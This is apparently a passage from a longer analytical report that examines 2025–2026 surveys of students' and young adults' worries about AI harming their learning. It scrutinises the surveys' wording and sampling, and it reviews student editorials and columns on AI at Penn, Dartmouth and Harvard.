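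A survey by Fizz, which runs a social media app for college students, gives some support to this account. In the results Fizz announced on 17 November 2026, 55.7% of students said they would permanently ban AI "tomorrow". Among those who used AI several times a day, 46.7% felt significant pressure to use it because they feared falling behind in the job market, and 67.6% said their schoolwork would become much harder without it.

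People can use AI and still want it banned, because a ban would also stop their competitors from using it, while quitting alone would not. But Fizz's headline, that Gen Z wants to quit AI and can't, goes further than its results support. Only about one in five of the heaviest users would ban AI, so support for a ban among everyone else must be above 55.7%. As in Gallup's survey, hostility is greatest among people who use AI less. More than half of the heaviest users did not report significant pressure over jobs, and Fizz gave no figure for students as a whole. Only 3.7% of students ranked AI skills as the most valuable advantage for a successful career, compared with 27% for communication and people skills. The fear of falling behind may therefore come more from wanting to keep pace with other applicants than from believing that AI skills are very valuable.

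The survey is also weaker evidence than Gallup's. Fizz reports 9,727 answers to the first question from students across 791 campus communities, but only 5,282 students answered the last one, 46% fewer. Students with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to finish. The announcement gives no margin of error and doesn't mention random selection or weighting. It paraphrases the questions instead of printing them in full, so it is unclear whether students chose between a ban and other options such as tighter rules. Respondents may also have answered the question about making AI disappear overnight to express irritation, not because they would vote for such a policy.

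### What schools have changed

Schools have become much more permissive. The share of K-12 students who said their school had rules on AI rose from 51% in 2025 to 74% in 2026. Among students at schools with rules, 65% said they could use AI for schoolwork, up from 55%. About 48% of all students (65% of 74%) therefore said their school's rules allowed it, up from 28% in 2025. Walsh's article mistakenly applies the 65% to all students. Gallup counts students as having permission even if it depends on the teacher or the assignment, so some of the 48% may have it in only a few classes.

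Schools have been quicker to allow AI than to provide it. 49% of K-12 students could access AI tools on a school computer, up from 36%, but only 28% said their school provided tools for schoolwork. At least 20% of students therefore had permission to use AI without getting a tool from their school. Hrynowski suggests that schools short of money may tell students to use a free version of ChatGPT or Claude, or whatever their family pays for. Those are general-purpose products, and a student using one at home may have no teacher nearby to ask for hints instead of answers.

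The Walton Family Foundation reports that 78% of Gen Z think schools should allow AI in the classroom, while 22% want a complete ban. But permission doesn't appear to drive use. In 2025, 53% of high school students used AI at least weekly, and in 2026, 56% of K-12 students did. This difference is well within the margin of error, even though the share of students with permission rose 20 points. Many students were evidently using AI before their school had set a policy on it.

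### Would guidance ease the worry?

Gallup argues that schools and employers should teach people to use AI for clear purposes, in ways that build skills instead of replacing them. Hrynowski told Walsh that students become "a little bit less anxious, a little less angry" and more hopeful when a trusted adult, such as a teacher, shows them a good way to learn with AI. He gave no figures in the interview.

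The published figures mostly measure students' confidence. In 2025, 57% of students whose schools allowed AI expected to know how to use it after graduation, compared with 32% of those whose schools did not, according to the Walton Family Foundation. That gap is 25 percentage points, so the first group was 78% more likely to feel prepared, not "25% more likely" as the foundation says. Students at schools that allowed AI were also more likely to think they would need it at work (53% versus 36%).

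These comparisons can't show that guidance eases worry about learning. A student can feel able to use a chatbot and still expect it to weaken careful thinking. Gallup also asked whether schools had rules and allowed AI, not whether teachers showed students how to use it well. In 2025, 39% of students in the richest counties said their school allowed AI, compared with 15% in the poorest, so greater confidence may partly reflect money, better equipment or parents who use AI at work.

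Between the two surveys, the share of students at schools with AI rules rose sharply, while excitement and hope about AI fell across Gen Z. This does not prove that rules fail, since feelings might have worsened further without them, and Gallup did not publish the change in feelings for K-12 students separately. A better test would randomly assign some classes to lessons on using AI and compare their worries with those of other classes a few months later.

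Such a test should measure learning as well as worry. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) describes a University of Southern California study in which most students used tools like ChatGPT as shortcuts unless their professors actively guided them towards more thoughtful use. If guidance changes how students work, it could protect their learning even if they remain worried. But lessons that only made students more comfortable with AI could ease a useful worry without stopping the shortcuts.

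## Do other surveys find the same worry?

Other surveys find the same worry, but how common it is depends heavily on the question. About four in ten young people see harm when asked about their own learning or ideas, while two thirds or more see it when asked about students in general or about what AI *can* do.

### A rising worry among students

RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed students about AI and critical thinking more than once in 2025. Schwartz and Diliberti (2026) report in *More Students Use AI for Homework* that both the use of AI for homework and the belief that it harms critical thinking grew. The share of students who believed this rose from 54% in February to 67% in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). The December survey had 1,214 respondents. According to MeriTalk SLG, a news site on technology in government, they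 judged a statement about *increased* use of AI for schoolwork, so a student could agree while thinking that current use is harmless.

*Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) reports that the share of students who were worried rose from 48% to 68% in middle school and from 55% to 65% in high school. In December, 70% of college students shared the concern.

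Gallup's figures allow a rough check on whether chance could explain these changes. The check assumes that RAND's weighting reduced precision as much as Gallup's did, that both RAND surveys were the same size, and that a third of the respondents were at each level of education. On those assumptions, a change of less than about 10 points at one level could easily be chance. The rise among middle school students is twice that, but the rise among high school students barely reaches it. For all students together, the threshold would be about 6 points, less than half the actual rise.

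Gallup's results moved the other way over almost the same period. The share of Gen Z who expected AI to hurt their own careful thinking fell from 49% in March 2025 to 42% a year later. This may be partly because RAND surveyed only students, while many of Gallup's respondents had finished their education. RAND's statement was also about AI's effect on students' thinking in general, while Gallup asked respondents about their own lives. Students may have become surer that AI harms other students without becoming more afraid for themselves. Misuse by classmates may have become easier to notice as more students used AI for homework, which RAND found rose from 48% in May to 62% in December. This is a guess, because neither organisation has published answers to both questions from the same people.

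News reports blur the distinction, as they did with Gallup's learning question. Prothero writes that students are worried about "their critical thinking skills", which sounds like a fear for themselves, but the RAND report's title mentions only critical thinking.

Most of the worried students in RAND's survey used AI for homework anyway. Of the students who used it, 60% thought it harmed critical thinking, compared with 78% of those who did not, according to eSchool News. Since 62% of students were users, about 37 in every 100 students were worried users and 30 were worried non-users. Only a minority of users in Gallup's survey felt angry or anxious about AI, so these feelings are evidently less common among users than the belief that AI does harm.

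Female students were more worried than male students (75% against 59%), a gap too large to attribute to chance. Gallup reported a difference in the same direction but gave no figures.

### What the 92% refers to

The known results of Gallup's separate studies of college students concern other matters, so they don't fill the gap left by its Gen Z survey. One finding, that 42% of bachelor's students had reconsidered their major, is mainly about careers. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon note that surveys by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation found that 57% of US undergraduates use AI weekly.

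Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, who are economists at Dartmouth College, an elite university in New Hampshire, asked college students directly about harm to learning. They surveyed three groups between June and September 2026:

- 1,003 students at four-year colleges across the United States, whom they found through the survey company College Pulse and weighted to represent the country
- 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates, about a quarter of the student body
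- 332 students about to start at Dartmouth

They call the third group "graduating high school seniors" in their paper's abstract, but everyone in it had been admitted to Dartmouth, so the group's answers are a poor guide to American high school seniors in general.

The abstract also states that 92% of "students" agree that using AI is harmful to writing, but that figure covers only the Dartmouth undergraduates. In the national sample, 84% agreed (Dartmouth, 2026). If both were simple random samples, chance would explain a gap of only about 3 points, so Dartmouth students probably do agree more often than others. But the Dartmouth figures are unweighted, and women and international students were more likely to answer. International students made up 26% of the sample and 13% of the student body.

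The wording matters more than the 8-point difference. According to Dartmouth's website, the national statement was that using AI for writing "can hurt" the development of students' writing skills, a much weaker claim than the abstract's "is harmful". Almost anyone could agree with it, including a student who uses AI every day and thinks it harms only careless classmates. So the 84% shows that few students think using AI for writing is free of risk, but not that 84% expect their own writing to get worse.

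### Uses that students think help

The same students reported benefits. In the national sample, 61% used AI to explain difficult concepts, and 52% said that working back and forth with it gives better results than they or the AI would produce alone. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon add that students value AI for making practice quizzes and study guides and for moving research projects along. These answers are compatible with the 84%, because a student may learn chemistry from a chatbot's explanations and still believe that having it write essays leaves people unable to write their own.

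Opinion at Dartmouth varied more by subject than by year of study. Among science students, 70% said AI deepens their understanding, compared with 48% in the arts and humanities. Science students were also more likely to say it makes them more confident in their reasoning (57% against 40%). This may be because a physics student who reads an explanation of one problem still has another to solve, whereas in a history course writing the argument is often the exercise itself.

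The mix of subjects can therefore affect a survey's totals. *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026) reports that only 4% of the national sample studied arts and humanities. That is about 40 people, too few for a useful separate figure. However, if the national gap between subjects resembles Dartmouth's, doubling the share of arts students would change a total by only about one point.

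### Their own misuse and their peers'

Students reported far more harmful use of AI by their peers than by themselves. The table gives the national figures from Whitford's article, ordered by how many students said they did each thing themselves.

| Use of AI | Do it themselves | Say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste text with little editing or reflection | 8% | 50% |
| Get problem-set answers without taking time to understand them | 11% | 49% |
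| Draft essays | 23% | 54% |
| Outline papers or projects | 35% | 50% |
| Summarise assigned readings | 39% | 60% |
| Explain difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |

As with Gallup's question about classmates, the second column doesn't show how many students misuse AI, because a student who knows only one peer who does may still say that peers do it. If 11% of students get answers without trying to understand them, a student who knows the habits of six randomly chosen peers has about a 50% chance of knowing at least one who does this (1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50).

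Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon consider this possibility and two others: that students hide their own cheating, and that they overestimate how often others cheat. They doubt that students are simply reporting the worst behaviour they have seen, because students' answers about themselves and their peers match "quite nicely" for some other uses. The match is clearest for explaining concepts. If students answered "yes" whenever they knew one peer who did something, nearly all of them would have said their peers use AI for explanations, but only 58% did.

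The match may be a coincidence, though. Students' reports of their own use range from 8% to 61%, while their reports of their peers' use stay between 49% and 60% across tasks. This suggests that many students believe everybody uses AI and answer every question about peers accordingly. The two reports will then agree on any task where students' own use happens to be about 60%. For outlines, another use that may help learning, they differ by 15 points.

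The order of the questions may also have widened the gap. The researchers asked about peers first, so a student who had just described classmates' shortcuts may have wanted to seem different. But students may have less reason to hide their own AI use than one would expect. In RAND's survey, only 45% of students considered it cheating to get homework answers from AI.

Other campuses show a similar pattern. The University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* found that 20% of students always or usually use AI, but 74% believe their peers use it that often. At the University of Chicago, 60% of 338 undergraduates said they used AI, and 90% thought the average student did. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, infers that students under-report their own use, overestimate their peers' use, or both. But the two Chicago figures don't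 conflict, because if 60% of students use AI, the 90% are right that the typical student does.

Such beliefs can make students feel pressure to use AI themselves. In the national sample, 70% said AI has made take-home work unfair, and 39% felt they had to use AI because their peers do. At Dartmouth, 40% of undergraduates felt this pressure, but only 14% of incoming students did. Both groups had gone through the same admissions process, so something about college, such as harder courses or talk among students, may create the pressure. The researchers plan to repeat the survey every year, which could show whether the 332 incoming students come to feel it too.

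### Surveys in which benefits come first

Teenagers who use AI for schoolwork mostly say it helps them. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), from a non-profit that reviews media for families, covers 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, surveyed from 30 April to 14 May 2026. Seven in ten used AI for schoolwork, and those users rated four statements:

| Statement | Users who agreed |
|---|---|
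| AI helps me understand my schoolwork, not just finish it faster | 66% |
| AI makes me a more successful student | 51% |
| I feel I'm missing out on learning when I use AI to complete assignments | 39% |
| I come up with fewer of my own ideas because AI is available | 38% |

The margin of error for users is about ±5 points, so clearly more of them report better understanding than report missing out on learning. The two shares add up to 105%, so at least 5% of users agreed with both statements, and as many as 39% may have. The first statement is about using AI in general and the third is about using it to complete assignments, so a teenager who does both could sensibly agree with both statements.

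The survey has two weaknesses. About a third of the respondents came from an opt-in panel, although the research organisation NORC adjusted their answers to resemble those of its randomly recruited panel. The survey also put the statements only to AI users, so it may have missed teenagers who avoid AI because they distrust it.

Common Sense Media announced the results under the headline *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking*, but none of the published questions measured critical thinking. The headline seems to rest on the 63% of users who get answers from AI. That figure includes the 35% who improve the answer using what they know, which takes some thought. A larger share (77%) use AI for help without direct answers, such as checking finished work. Harmful use is still substantial, since a quarter of users, or roughly one in six of all teenagers, hand in an AI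 answer as it is. The one-in-six share is about twice the 8% of college students who admitted to copying and pasting. The teenagers may be less careful, but their question also sounded less accusatory because it did not mention "little editing or reflection".

Studies of college students also find many uses that could support learning. Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed students at a selective US college for *Generative AI in Higher Education* and found that more than 80% used AI for academic work. These users mainly wanted explanations and feedback, though some had it write essays. Students who believed that AI benefits education were much more likely to use it, so praise from users partly reflects who chose to use it. At Michigan, 72% of the students who used AI for writing named feedback as a key benefit, while 28% had it produce a first draft and 14% a whole text.

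In the *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) from HEPI, a higher education think tank, 68% of British students said AI skills are essential to thrive in today's world, and 48% felt that teaching staff were helping them develop those skills. But students can consider AI skills essential for work and still think that using AI weakens other skills.

Many students say AI helps them understand their work, but far fewer say it helps them think better. In a survey at St. Olaf College in Minnesota, 12% of students said AI helps them think more critically "very much" or "quite a bit", and 46% said "not at all" (*Generative AI Usage in Education Infographic*, 2026). The 529 respondents were 34% of those invited. The reported answers include no option for harm, so the 46% may include both students who think AI harms their critical thinking and students who see no effect. Gallup's question did include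 an option for harm, and only 25% of Gen Z expected AI to help them think carefully.

### Do older adults share the worry?

Unease about AI in general is common at every age. In June 2026, 55% of American adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51% of those aged 30 to 49, 47% of those aged 50 to 64 and 59% of those 65 and older (Pew Research Center data, reported in Axios, *AI optimism fades among young adults*, 2026). The survey covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of ±1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Margins for single age groups are wider, so the 4-point difference between the two youngest groups may be due to chance.

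Concern about AI has grown more among young adults than among adults overall. About 31% of young adults were mostly concerned in 2021, and 55% are now, a rise of 24 points. Among all adults, the share rose from 37% to 52% (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Young adults were less worried than the public in 2021 and are now about as worried, or slightly more.

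Pew's question doesn't mention learning, and worry about jobs may explain much of the change, since 73% of the under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades. Which age groups are more worried also depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026) shows that, in a February 2026 survey, younger adults were more likely than older ones to expect AI to have a negative effect on society and on themselves over the next 20 years.

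Pew's research with teenagers is more informative about learning because they explained their concerns in their own words. About a quarter of teenagers were concerned about AI's effect on society. Their most common reason was that people will rely on AI too much and lose creativity and critical thinking, a Pew researcher told Fortune (2026). But fewer than a quarter of all teenagers gave this reason, far below the shares who agree when a survey question mentions the harm.

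Parents were more worried than students about AI's effect on learning, while school district leaders were much less worried. In RAND's early 2025 round, 61% of parents agreed that greater use of AI may harm students' critical thinking, compared with 55% of high school students, 48% of middle school students and 22% of district leaders.

*Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (Holquist, 2026) found that parents of middle and high school students were concerned about AI's effects on learning but wanted schools to teach responsible use. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026), which reports on RAND's survey of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teenagers, found that higher-income parents use AI more and encourage their children to do the same.

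College teachers are the most worried. Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey* (2026) polled 1,057 faculty members in November 2025 and found that 90% thought generative AI would diminish students' critical thinking, and 66% expected a large effect. 95% expected students to rely on AI too much. Teachers can judge the quality of the work students hand in, but they can't see how most of it was made. They also have more reason to remember the essays a chatbot wrote than the ones where it helped a student understand the subject.

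### Why the percentages differ

The largest differences between the surveys seem to come from whose learning the question is about. Among students who use AI for homework, 60% told RAND that it harms critical thinking. In the Common Sense Media survey, 39% of teenage users felt that they themselves were missing out on learning. Both groups were responding to a statement about harm, so question format can't easily explain the gap. Some of it may come from age, or from the difference between critical thinking and learning. Still, the gap fits the Dartmouth finding that students see misuse mainly in other people. If students think their peers copy and paste while they ask for explanations, they can expect AI to harm students in general and still feel fairly safe.

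Asking whether AI can do harm, rather than whether it will, also raises the figure. Agreement that AI "can hurt" writing reached 84%, while 42% of Gen Z expected it to hurt their own careful thinking. But the two questions differ in other ways, including the skill and person they ask about and the answer options, so we can't tell from them how much the word "can" added.

The skill and the time frame appear to matter less. In Gallup's 2026 survey, similar shares expected harm to each of the three abilities, including 38% for coming up with new ideas. In Common Sense Media's survey, 38% of AI users said they were already having fewer new ideas. The exact match is a coincidence, given the margins of error and the different groups surveyed, but the results don't suggest that people fear much more harm than they already report.

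On every 2026 survey question about whether AI harms learning, thinking, writing or ideas, at least 38% of young people said that it does, will or can. A majority said so only when the question was about students in general, about a possible harm, or about AI built for speed. The table includes Pew's question about daily life because news reports often cite it alongside the others, but it doesn't belong in this comparison.

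| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, Feb–Mar 2026 | AI built for speed will make learning harder | 80% likely |
| Gallup | The same people | Effect on their own careful thinking | 42% hurt, 25% help |
| Schwartz and Diliberti (RAND) | 1,214 people aged 12 to 29, Dec 2025 | More AI in schoolwork harms critical thinking | 67% agree |
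| Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon | 1,003 US college students, Sept 2026 | AI can hurt writing skills | 84% agree |
| Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon | 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates, from June 2026 | AI can hurt writing skills | 92% agree |
| Common Sense Media | 665 AI users aged 13 to 17, Apr–May 2026 | Effects on their own schoolwork | 66% understand better, 39% miss out on learning |
| St. Olaf College | 529 students, published May 2026 | AI helps them think more critically | 12% a lot, 46% not at all |
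| McClain and Park (Pew) | US adults under 30, June 2026 | More AI in daily life | 55% more concerned than excited |
| Elon University | 1,057 college faculty, Nov 2025 | AI will diminish students' critical thinking | 90% agree |

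## What did students at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere write?

The University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper, *The Daily Pennsylvanian*, printed the editorial *Penn has an AI problem* on 19 March 2026. The editorial ends with the claim that AI "cannot coexist with education", which is much stronger than anything Gallup asked about. It appeared two weeks after Gallup's last respondents had answered and three weeks before Gallup published the results, so neither the editorial nor the survey could have influenced the other.

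The editorial gives the majority view of the newspaper's editorial board, a small group that works separately from its reporters. It does not measure what Penn's more than 10,000 undergraduates think. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) listed it first among its most-read articles soon after publication, but people also click on articles they disagree with.

### The board's argument

The board builds its case in six steps:

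1. **Penn has expanded its AI teaching very quickly.** In 2024 it became the first Ivy League university with an AI major, which replaced systems engineering. It now has 10 undergraduate, 21 graduate and eight doctoral programmes in the field, and has planned an "AI Month" for April. The board accepts that much of this makes sense for a university that fears falling behind.
2. **Nearly all students use AI.** In a spring 2024 survey by a student committee, 83% of Penn undergraduates said they had used it for academic purposes. The board puts the national figure for 2025 at 90%.
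3. **AI use does harm.** Students come to rely on it too much, talk to each other less, pick up false or biased information, and think less critically.
4. **The rules are unclear.** Penn has no university-wide policy on AI in the classroom. Some professors forbid it, while others encourage students to develop an argument with it.
5. **Penn presents AI as unavoidable.** Its programmes and events teach students that AI is "a prerequisite for living", at a time when they already fear that it will take their jobs.
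6. **AI can only degrade education.** Universities are among the last places where people can wrestle with human thought, and AI is corrupting them.

The conclusion depends most on the third step, but the board mostly asserts it, calling the drawbacks "widely documented" without describing a single study. The second step is better supported, but it shows less than it seems to because the 83% includes both students who once asked a chatbot to explain an equation and students who have it write every essay.

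### Does Penn have an AI policy?

The newspaper's reporters seem to contradict the board on this. Six weeks before the editorial, The Daily Pennsylvanian reported that Penn had announced a "University-wide AI policy" in November 2023. Its article *How Penn faculty are adapting to artificial intelligence* (2025) also mentions an official policy, although its *Here's how AI has changed the way Penn faculty grade, teach courses* (2025) uses the word "guidelines".

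"Guidelines" is the better word for Penn's *AI guidance*, because its introduction warns readers not to treat it as a final policy. The guidance applies to everyone at the university. It asks people to disclose their use of AI, check what it produces and protect private data, but leaves the rules for coursework to instructors. The university's teaching centre, Penn CETLI, confirms that Penn "does not have a standardized policy on student AI use", so the board is right about the classroom.

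The board exaggerates when it describes students as "completely in the dark", though. When a course has no AI rule, Penn's default is to treat help from AI like help from another person. A student who may not have a friend write an essay may not have a chatbot write it either. Penn's undergraduate deans also told instructors to state clearly how students may use AI in each course (Ghrist, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Core Principles for Undergraduate Teaching and Learning*). Some instructors may ignore this, but the board doesn't estimate how many.

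The board also misstates a rule about detection software. It writes that professors need students' explicit permission to check work for AI, but the guidance is only that professors should tell students they will use such software.

AI policies differ between courses partly by design. The Daily Pennsylvanian interviewed several faculty members in late 2024 for *College leadership, faculty refute ‘one size fits all’ approach to AI policy*, and all of them opposed a single policy. Peter Struck, dean of the College of Arts and Sciences, considered one impractical because courses have such different aims. A uniform rule would be easier to remember, but it would have to suit both a programming class and a poetry seminar.

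### The 300 million jobs

According to the editorial, Goldman Sachs reports that AI could replace 300 million full-time jobs by 2030. The bank wrote only that AI could "expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation", and it did not tie that figure to 2030.

The bank's economists estimated that AI could automate roughly a quarter to a half of the workload in about two thirds of US occupations. If AI can do a quarter of the work in each of four jobs, that counts as the equivalent of one full-time job, even if all four people stay employed. The economists expected AI to complement most jobs, not replace them.

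This mistake doesn't affect the board's case about learning, because AI could weaken students' thinking without taking any jobs. But it does affect the fifth step, where the board argues that students can't protect themselves from unemployment with the tool that threatens them. If AI takes over parts of most jobs and leaves people to do the rest, graduates who use it well should have an advantage, which is a reason for Penn to teach it.

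### Do the premises support the conclusion?

Even if all the board's facts were right, they would not show that AI can only degrade education. Much of the evidence in the first step is about AI as a subject of study. A machine-learning student has to learn a lot of mathematics, and the degree doesn't require using a chatbot to do the homework. The board concedes that Penn would never explicitly endorse generative AI for schoolwork.

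Penn does promote AI. Kadaba's *Guiding Education's AI Revolution* describes new degrees, new hires and research on AI at the university's education school. But its opening example is an app that writes practice questions for a college admission test and adjusts their difficulty to the student. Such an app gives students more practice, while the board objects to tools that do the practice for them.

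The fourth step is also hard to reconcile with the sixth. If AI always damaged education, clear rules for using it would be no better than vague ones, and the only sensible rule would be a ban. The board complains that the rules are inconsistent, which implies that good rules would help. It also mentions that some students use AI "to help" and "to teach", but never explains why those uses must do harm.

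The conclusion might still hold if helpful uses always led to harmful ones, perhaps because a tired student with a deadline will take the answer whatever the rules allow. Popp, who interviewed 16 Penn students in autumn 2025 for the university's alumni magazine, *The Pennsylvania Gazette*, found some signs of this. Elias Chavez, an engineering student, had regularly asked ChatGPT for step-by-step help in a first-year physics course. "It didn't help me on the midterms, that's for sure," he said. The next year he worked from his textbook and online videos and did better in a harder course, though he may simply have become better at physics.

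Chris Callison-Burch, a computer science professor, noticed something similar in an AI course with about 650 students. He put questions on the exam that should have been easy for anyone who had done the homework without a chatbot. Two thirds of the class got one wrong, and 80% got another wrong. He doesn't think the students were cheating, and suspects that chatbots create an "illusion of understanding" even in people who use them conscientiously. But he gave no results from an earlier class for comparison, so the questions may just have been harder than he thought.

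Other examples in Popp's article suggest that the slide isn't inevitable. Robert Ghrist, a mathematics professor, builds a chatbot for each of his courses and instructs it to assume that students know only what earlier weeks covered. One mode quizzes them with harder and harder questions. Bhuvnesh Jain, an astrophysicist who teaches an introduction to AI, bans laptops in class but encourages students to have AI write practice quizzes from their notes. If even one such use improves learning, the board's conclusion is false as written. Students speak well of Ghrist's chatbots, but their praise doesn't prove that they learned more, since Callison-Burch's students presumably also felt that they understood the material.

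Popp also sat in on a seminar about AI for a dozen first-year students and asked who was glad to be in college while AI tools exist. All of them raised their hands. When he asked again at the end of the term, they all did so again, though one student raised a hand only halfway. These students had chosen a seminar on AI and were voting in front of one another, so their answers are no more representative of Penn than the editorial board's views are.

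The board's premises support clearer rules, less promotion of AI, and some protected time for students to work without it, but its editorial doesn't propose these or any other changes.

### The professors' proposal

A group of Penn faculty and researchers wrote a white paper on critical reading, writing and research, which the Price Lab for Digital Humanities released in December 2025. Price Lab's *Critical Approaches to AI Working Group Releases Whitepaper* describes the paper's aim as "advocating for new forms of AI-free instruction". The group shares the board's fears and warns of "shallower knowledge" and "skill atrophy", according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn working group publishes white paper about AI use in classrooms*.

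The group suggests a traffic-light system, in which "green light" courses allow broad use of AI and "red light" courses prohibit it. JD Porter, one of its founders, said that responsibility for preventing misuse now falls on individual instructors and students, which he considers unworkable. He wants university-level policies that require some coursework to be done without AI.

Penn could require every student to take a few red-light courses and still let each instructor choose the colour, so the requirement doesn't have to conflict with the views of the professors who opposed a single policy. It is less clear who at Penn would impose it, since the co-chair of the university's AI Council told The Daily Pennsylvanian that the council does not "impose rules on anyone".

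The white paper also exposes a gap in Penn's default rule. The rule deals with honesty, and a student can follow it faithfully and still learn very little. The paper compares having AI summarise a text to asking a roommate what the text is about. Penn's rule would usually allow this, since students may talk to their roommates about a book, but a student who has only heard about a book hasn't practised reading it.

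Other Penn faculty have used AI in their teaching or their own studies. Instructors in the Japanese programme use it for speaking and listening practice. One of them, Megumu Tamura, said she is concerned with "what kind of learning it produces" rather than whether it works. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist, spent about 12 hours studying the sociologist Erving Goffman with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and judged the result comparable to a week of a master's course (The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn professor uses AI to develop master’s level course curriculum* (2026)). His success is weak evidence about undergraduates, because he is an experienced professor who wanted to learn, and his position is very different from that of a first-year student trying to get the work finished.

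### Penn's columnists

Individual columnists in the same newspaper mostly blamed teaching and assessment, and none went as far as the board. Diya Choksey, a second-year cognitive science student, wrote in The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) on 19 February about uploading a dull lecture's slides to ChatGPT, learning in 20 minutes what was scheduled to take 90, and getting the same grade. Professors have responded with attendance codes and, in one of Choksey's classes, location tracking, but Choksey thinks this misses the point.

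In the column, Choksey asks professors to give lectures that chatbots cannot replace, and praises a three-hour evening course in which the professor made more than 200 students wrestle with a question before he answered it. The argument is weakest on grading. If an exam tests only what is on the slides, a student can skip the lecture, get full marks and still miss whatever else it offered. The fault may then lie with the exam as much as with the lecture.

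Slinka-Petka (2025) also looks to professors, arguing in *Good teaching can kill AI* that higher academic standards would reduce AI use in humanities courses. An anecdote in The Daily Pennsylvanian (12 February 2026) fits this argument. Marie Dillard, a history student, recalled a course that students had rated 1.4 out of 4 for difficulty. Many of her classmates were business students, and some admitted to having ChatGPT do simple assignments. They had apparently chosen the course because it was easy, so harder work might have led them to take another course rather than do the work themselves.

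Amogh Sarangdhar, a master's student in computer science, warns of "intellectual atrophy" in *We are losing the point of education* (2026). Sarangdhar argues that people build a skill by repeating it, so students who hand the hardest thinking to AI get less practice. Sarangdhar accepts that AI can explain concepts and help a student who is stuck, and says the column is not a call for a ban.

Sarangdhar proposes a short oral defence. After handing in an essay, proof or project, students would spend five to ten minutes explaining their approach, the difficulties they had and what they would change. One machine-learning course at Penn introduced oral components in spring 2026. The method doesn't depend on detecting AI, because a student who used a chatbot and understood the work would pass, while one who copied its output without understanding it would struggle.

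The obvious obstacle is staff time. In a class the size of Callison-Burch's, one round of defences would take between 54 and 108 hours (650 students at five or ten minutes each). Split among ten teaching assistants, that is about five to eleven hours each, which is feasible once or twice a term but not every week. Sarangdhar anticipates this and suggests examining only some assignments or questioning students in small groups. Oral exams also favour confident speakers, a drawback that isn't discussed in the column.

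Aiyer (2025) took a different view, arguing that professors overestimate how much students use AI, that constant suspicion does more damage than the technology, and that students need trust and clear rules. Professors could be overestimating use even if 83% of undergraduates have used AI, because most of them may use it only occasionally. Popp also thought outright cheating was not a major problem at Penn, though students may be reluctant to admit cheating to an alumni magazine.

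### The argument at Dartmouth

Two students at Dartmouth College argued in May 2026 about whether the effort of learning has value in itself, after a professor unintentionally uploaded student work to Claude. Eli Moyse took the upload as a sign that AI was entering academic life too fast, and defended the inconvenience of boring books and problem sets. Taneja (2026), in *Learning is Inconvenient. So is Changing How We Do It*, replied that one professor's mistake proves little, and wrote, "If AI can do something, it should." Taneja argued that students should instead learn to judge what AI produces and notice when it is wrong.

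Taneja's main example was Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics. In April 2026 Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, unsolved since 1968, and received a valid proof. Price admitted not knowing what the problem was. Taneja presents this as the kind of work that increasingly matters, but it is an odd illustration of judgement, since Price needed other people to confirm that the proof was right. One reviewer was Terence Tao, among the world's leading mathematicians, who had learned the subject without AI.

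Moyse answered with a comparison to "model collapse", in which AI systems trained on the output of other AI systems get steadily worse. He argued that students who outsource their thinking will decline in the same way. He also described how working through the first volume of Marx's *Capital* had changed him.

In the next column, *The Apocalypse Will Save Us All*, Taneja (2026) wrote that a student who has AI summarise Marx "has not read Marx", and added, "Judgment trained on nothing is not judgment." This concedes Moyse's central point, because students must spend time making and reading arguments to learn to evaluate them. Taneja still blames the treatment of degrees as credentials, which is older than AI, and hopes that students will use the hours AI saves for serious reading, but notes that people have mostly spent such hours watching television.

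The two might agree on exams. Taneja had proposed testing essential skills in a room without laptops, and many Dartmouth professors already do this. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, even computer science students now write code with pen and paper. Such exams give students a reason to learn the material, but students still have to work out how to study and whether a chatbot will help.

### Who should hold back?

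*As Students in the AI Age, This Is the Choice We Face*, an October 2025 editorial in The Harvard Crimson, leaves much of the responsibility with students. Like the Penn editorial, it expresses the majority view of a student newspaper's board. The Harvard board values the slow work of reading and writing but sees why an ambitious student would skip it. The board writes that learning to produce code ChatGPT can generate at once has little immediate value. Since nobody knows which skills will keep their value, the board urges students to think through their own problem sets and professors to set work worth doing.

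A student who follows this advice may be at a disadvantage. A columnist in The Dartmouth (2026), Dartmouth's student newspaper, complained in March that in a class where the median grade is a B+, a student's grade can depend on whether the next student is using Claude. The column cites an Oxford study in which AI-written essays scored 60.46% on average and human essays 63.57%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the column concludes that AI essays do just as well. That goes too far, since a small study can miss a real gap of three points. But an essay that takes ten minutes is still tempting even if it scores slightly lower. That temptation adds to the pressure many students report to keep up with classmates, and it strengthens the case for shared rules or supervised exams.

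Some students want more AI in their courses. In *Dartmouth must do more to integrate AI into the classroom*, Nelson (2025) argued that students think of AI mostly as a cheating tool and are not ready for what is coming. The Penn board attributes similar reasoning to its university and rejects it.

### Opinion pieces and surveys

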